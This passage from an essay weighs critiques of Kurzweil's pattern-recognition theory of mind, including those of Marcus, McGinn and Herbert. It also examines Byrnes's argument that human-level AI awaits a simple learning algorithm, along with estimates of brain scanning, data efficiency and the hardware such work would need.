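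Another of Novella's reasons to expect slow progress was that technology may improve exponentially, but some problems also get exponentially harder. If each step toward understanding the brain takes ten times as much work as the last, and researchers' tools double in power every year, each step takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 years. Exponential growth then produces only steady progress. Novella's example was speech recognition, whose accuracy was improving ever more slowly in 2010. Neural networks have since made it far more accurate, so a slowdown with one method does not mean that the problem has become harder.

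In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) rejects Allen's emphasis on understanding and argues that scanning makes it possible to simulate systems nobody understands. That is true in principle, but at the speeds Zanichelli and colleagues give, twenty of the best microscopes would take about 1,200 years to scan one human brain. A scan also has to capture everything that affects how the neurons work, and researchers can't be sure what that includes without some understanding of the brain.

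### Objections to the theory itself

Kurzweil's theory of pattern recognition is meant to supply the understanding that Allen thought was missing. The psychologist Gary Marcus reviewed the theory for The New Yorker in *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012). He objected that Kurzweil had described a great deal of anatomy and asserted that it fit the theory, but had never built a computer model of the theory and compared its predictions with human behavior. Marcus also pointed out that evidence that the brain is organized does not show that it is organized as Kurzweil suggests.

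Marcus also found the theory generic. He argued that almost anything an animal does could count as recognizing patterns in a hierarchy, so the theory doesn't explain why people talk and rodents do not. He dated the idea to the late 1950s and thought Kurzweil's version was similar to the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and even closer to the work of Jeff Hawkins. In the book, Kurzweil distinguishes his model from Hawkins's by saying that his recognizers also store the expected size of each input and how much it varies, but his 72-byte figure leaves those numbers out.

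The computer scientist Simson Garfinkel reduced Kurzweil's plan to "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn." This description of a mind is very short, but someone following it would still have to do nearly all the work of building one.

Marcus's prediction about the technology has held up less well. He cited a Google system that had learned to recognize cats from 10 million videos but scored only 15.8 percent when choosing among 20,000 categories, and he concluded that hierarchical pattern recognizers "still stink." That score was about 3,000 times better than the 0.005 percent expected from random guessing. Descendants of that system now write software and hold conversations, which Marcus thought such recognizers could not come close to doing. But they are neural networks with billions of parameters, so their success supports learned hierarchies in general, not Kurzweil's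 specific recognizer. Kurzweil's theory still needs the test that Marcus asked for. In *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (Marcus, 2024), Kurzweil still expected human-level AI by 2029, and Marcus disagreed.

The philosopher Colin McGinn attacked Kurzweil's claim that thought is pattern recognition in The New York Review of Books in 2013. In the extract published as Berfrois' *Mind Out*, he observed that the theory closely resembles the machines that made Kurzweil successful. He considered recognition a part of perception, and asked what it had to do with imagination, mood, reasoning or an itch. Kurzweil would presumably answer that plans and procedures are patterns too, as in his example of brushing one's teeth. But broadening the word "pattern" in this way strengthens Marcus's complaint that the theory could fit anything.

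McGinn also thought that neurons cannot recognize anything. Piippo (2013), in *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*, quotes him as denying that one neuron literally "sends a signal" to another. In his view, it is people who recognize things, while neurons take part in chemical and electrical events. Saying that a neuron recognizes something means imagining a homunculus, a little person, inside the cell.

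The neuroscientist Joe Herbert disagreed in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that a conversation in Polish contains information even if the listener doesn't understand a word, and that neurons process information because the signals they receive determine how they respond. McGinn replied that Polish contains information only because somebody understands it. He compared neurons to wings, which enable a bird to fly but don't themselves fly.

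Kurzweil argued that if Watson's use of probabilities means it understands nothing, then brains understand nothing either. McGinn could accept that conclusion, since he attributes understanding to people rather than to their brains.

An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. A punched card has the same number of holes whether or not anyone reads it, and a circuit that responds to the printed word APPLE whenever a person would can do its job in a larger machine without "recognizing" anything in McGinn's sense. His objection matters more to someone who wants the machine to be conscious. But his list of things that recognition leaves out also matters to the engineer, because a machine without reasoning or imagination would not do what the neocortex does.

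### The case that only the algorithm is missing

Byrnes shares Kurzweil's confidence about hardware and guessed that a gaming computer would have enough power for a human-level mind, but his argument doesn't depend on Kurzweil's recognizers. He argues that the neocortex and some other parts of the brain start with little knowledge and acquire it with a general learning method. People have mastered physics, programming and spaceflight with brains that evolved before any of these existed, so evolution can't have supplied a separate program for each. The neocortex also has a similar structure throughout, which suggests that its parts learn by a common method.

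In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not yet discovered. He expects it to differ from today's language models and to need far less computing power for training. A small group might build a very capable system soon after finding it. On this view, the computing power used to train a language model is a poor guide to how much a machine that learns as people do would need.

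Children provide some support for this. A child hears perhaps 100 million words in the first dozen years, while the 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. There is evidently a way to learn language from much less data. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also learn from sight and touch, and the model has learned facts and languages that no child knows.

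Zador's work suggests that the child's advantage may lie partly in what it inherits. Byrnes accepts that innate drives from the brainstem and hypothalamus guide what the rest of the brain learns, though he thinks a machine could do without many of them. But areas of the neocortex also differ in their layers and connections, and evolution may have tuned thousands of such details. If human learning depends on these details, a working version could be complicated even if the core is simple.

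A second difficulty is that researchers have looked for general learning methods since the 1950s without finding the one the neocortex uses. This suggests that a fairly simple algorithm can stay hidden for a long time, as we would expect, since the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The evidence isn't decisive, because anyone could have said the same about language models in 2012.

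Finding the algorithm may also take much more hardware than running it, so the gaming computer might be enough for the finished mind but far too slow for developing it. A computer that learned at human speed would need 20 years to reach the level of a 20-year-old. To get the result of one experiment in a month, researchers would need a computer 240 times as fast, assuming the learning could be sped up that much. They would probably need to run many experiments.
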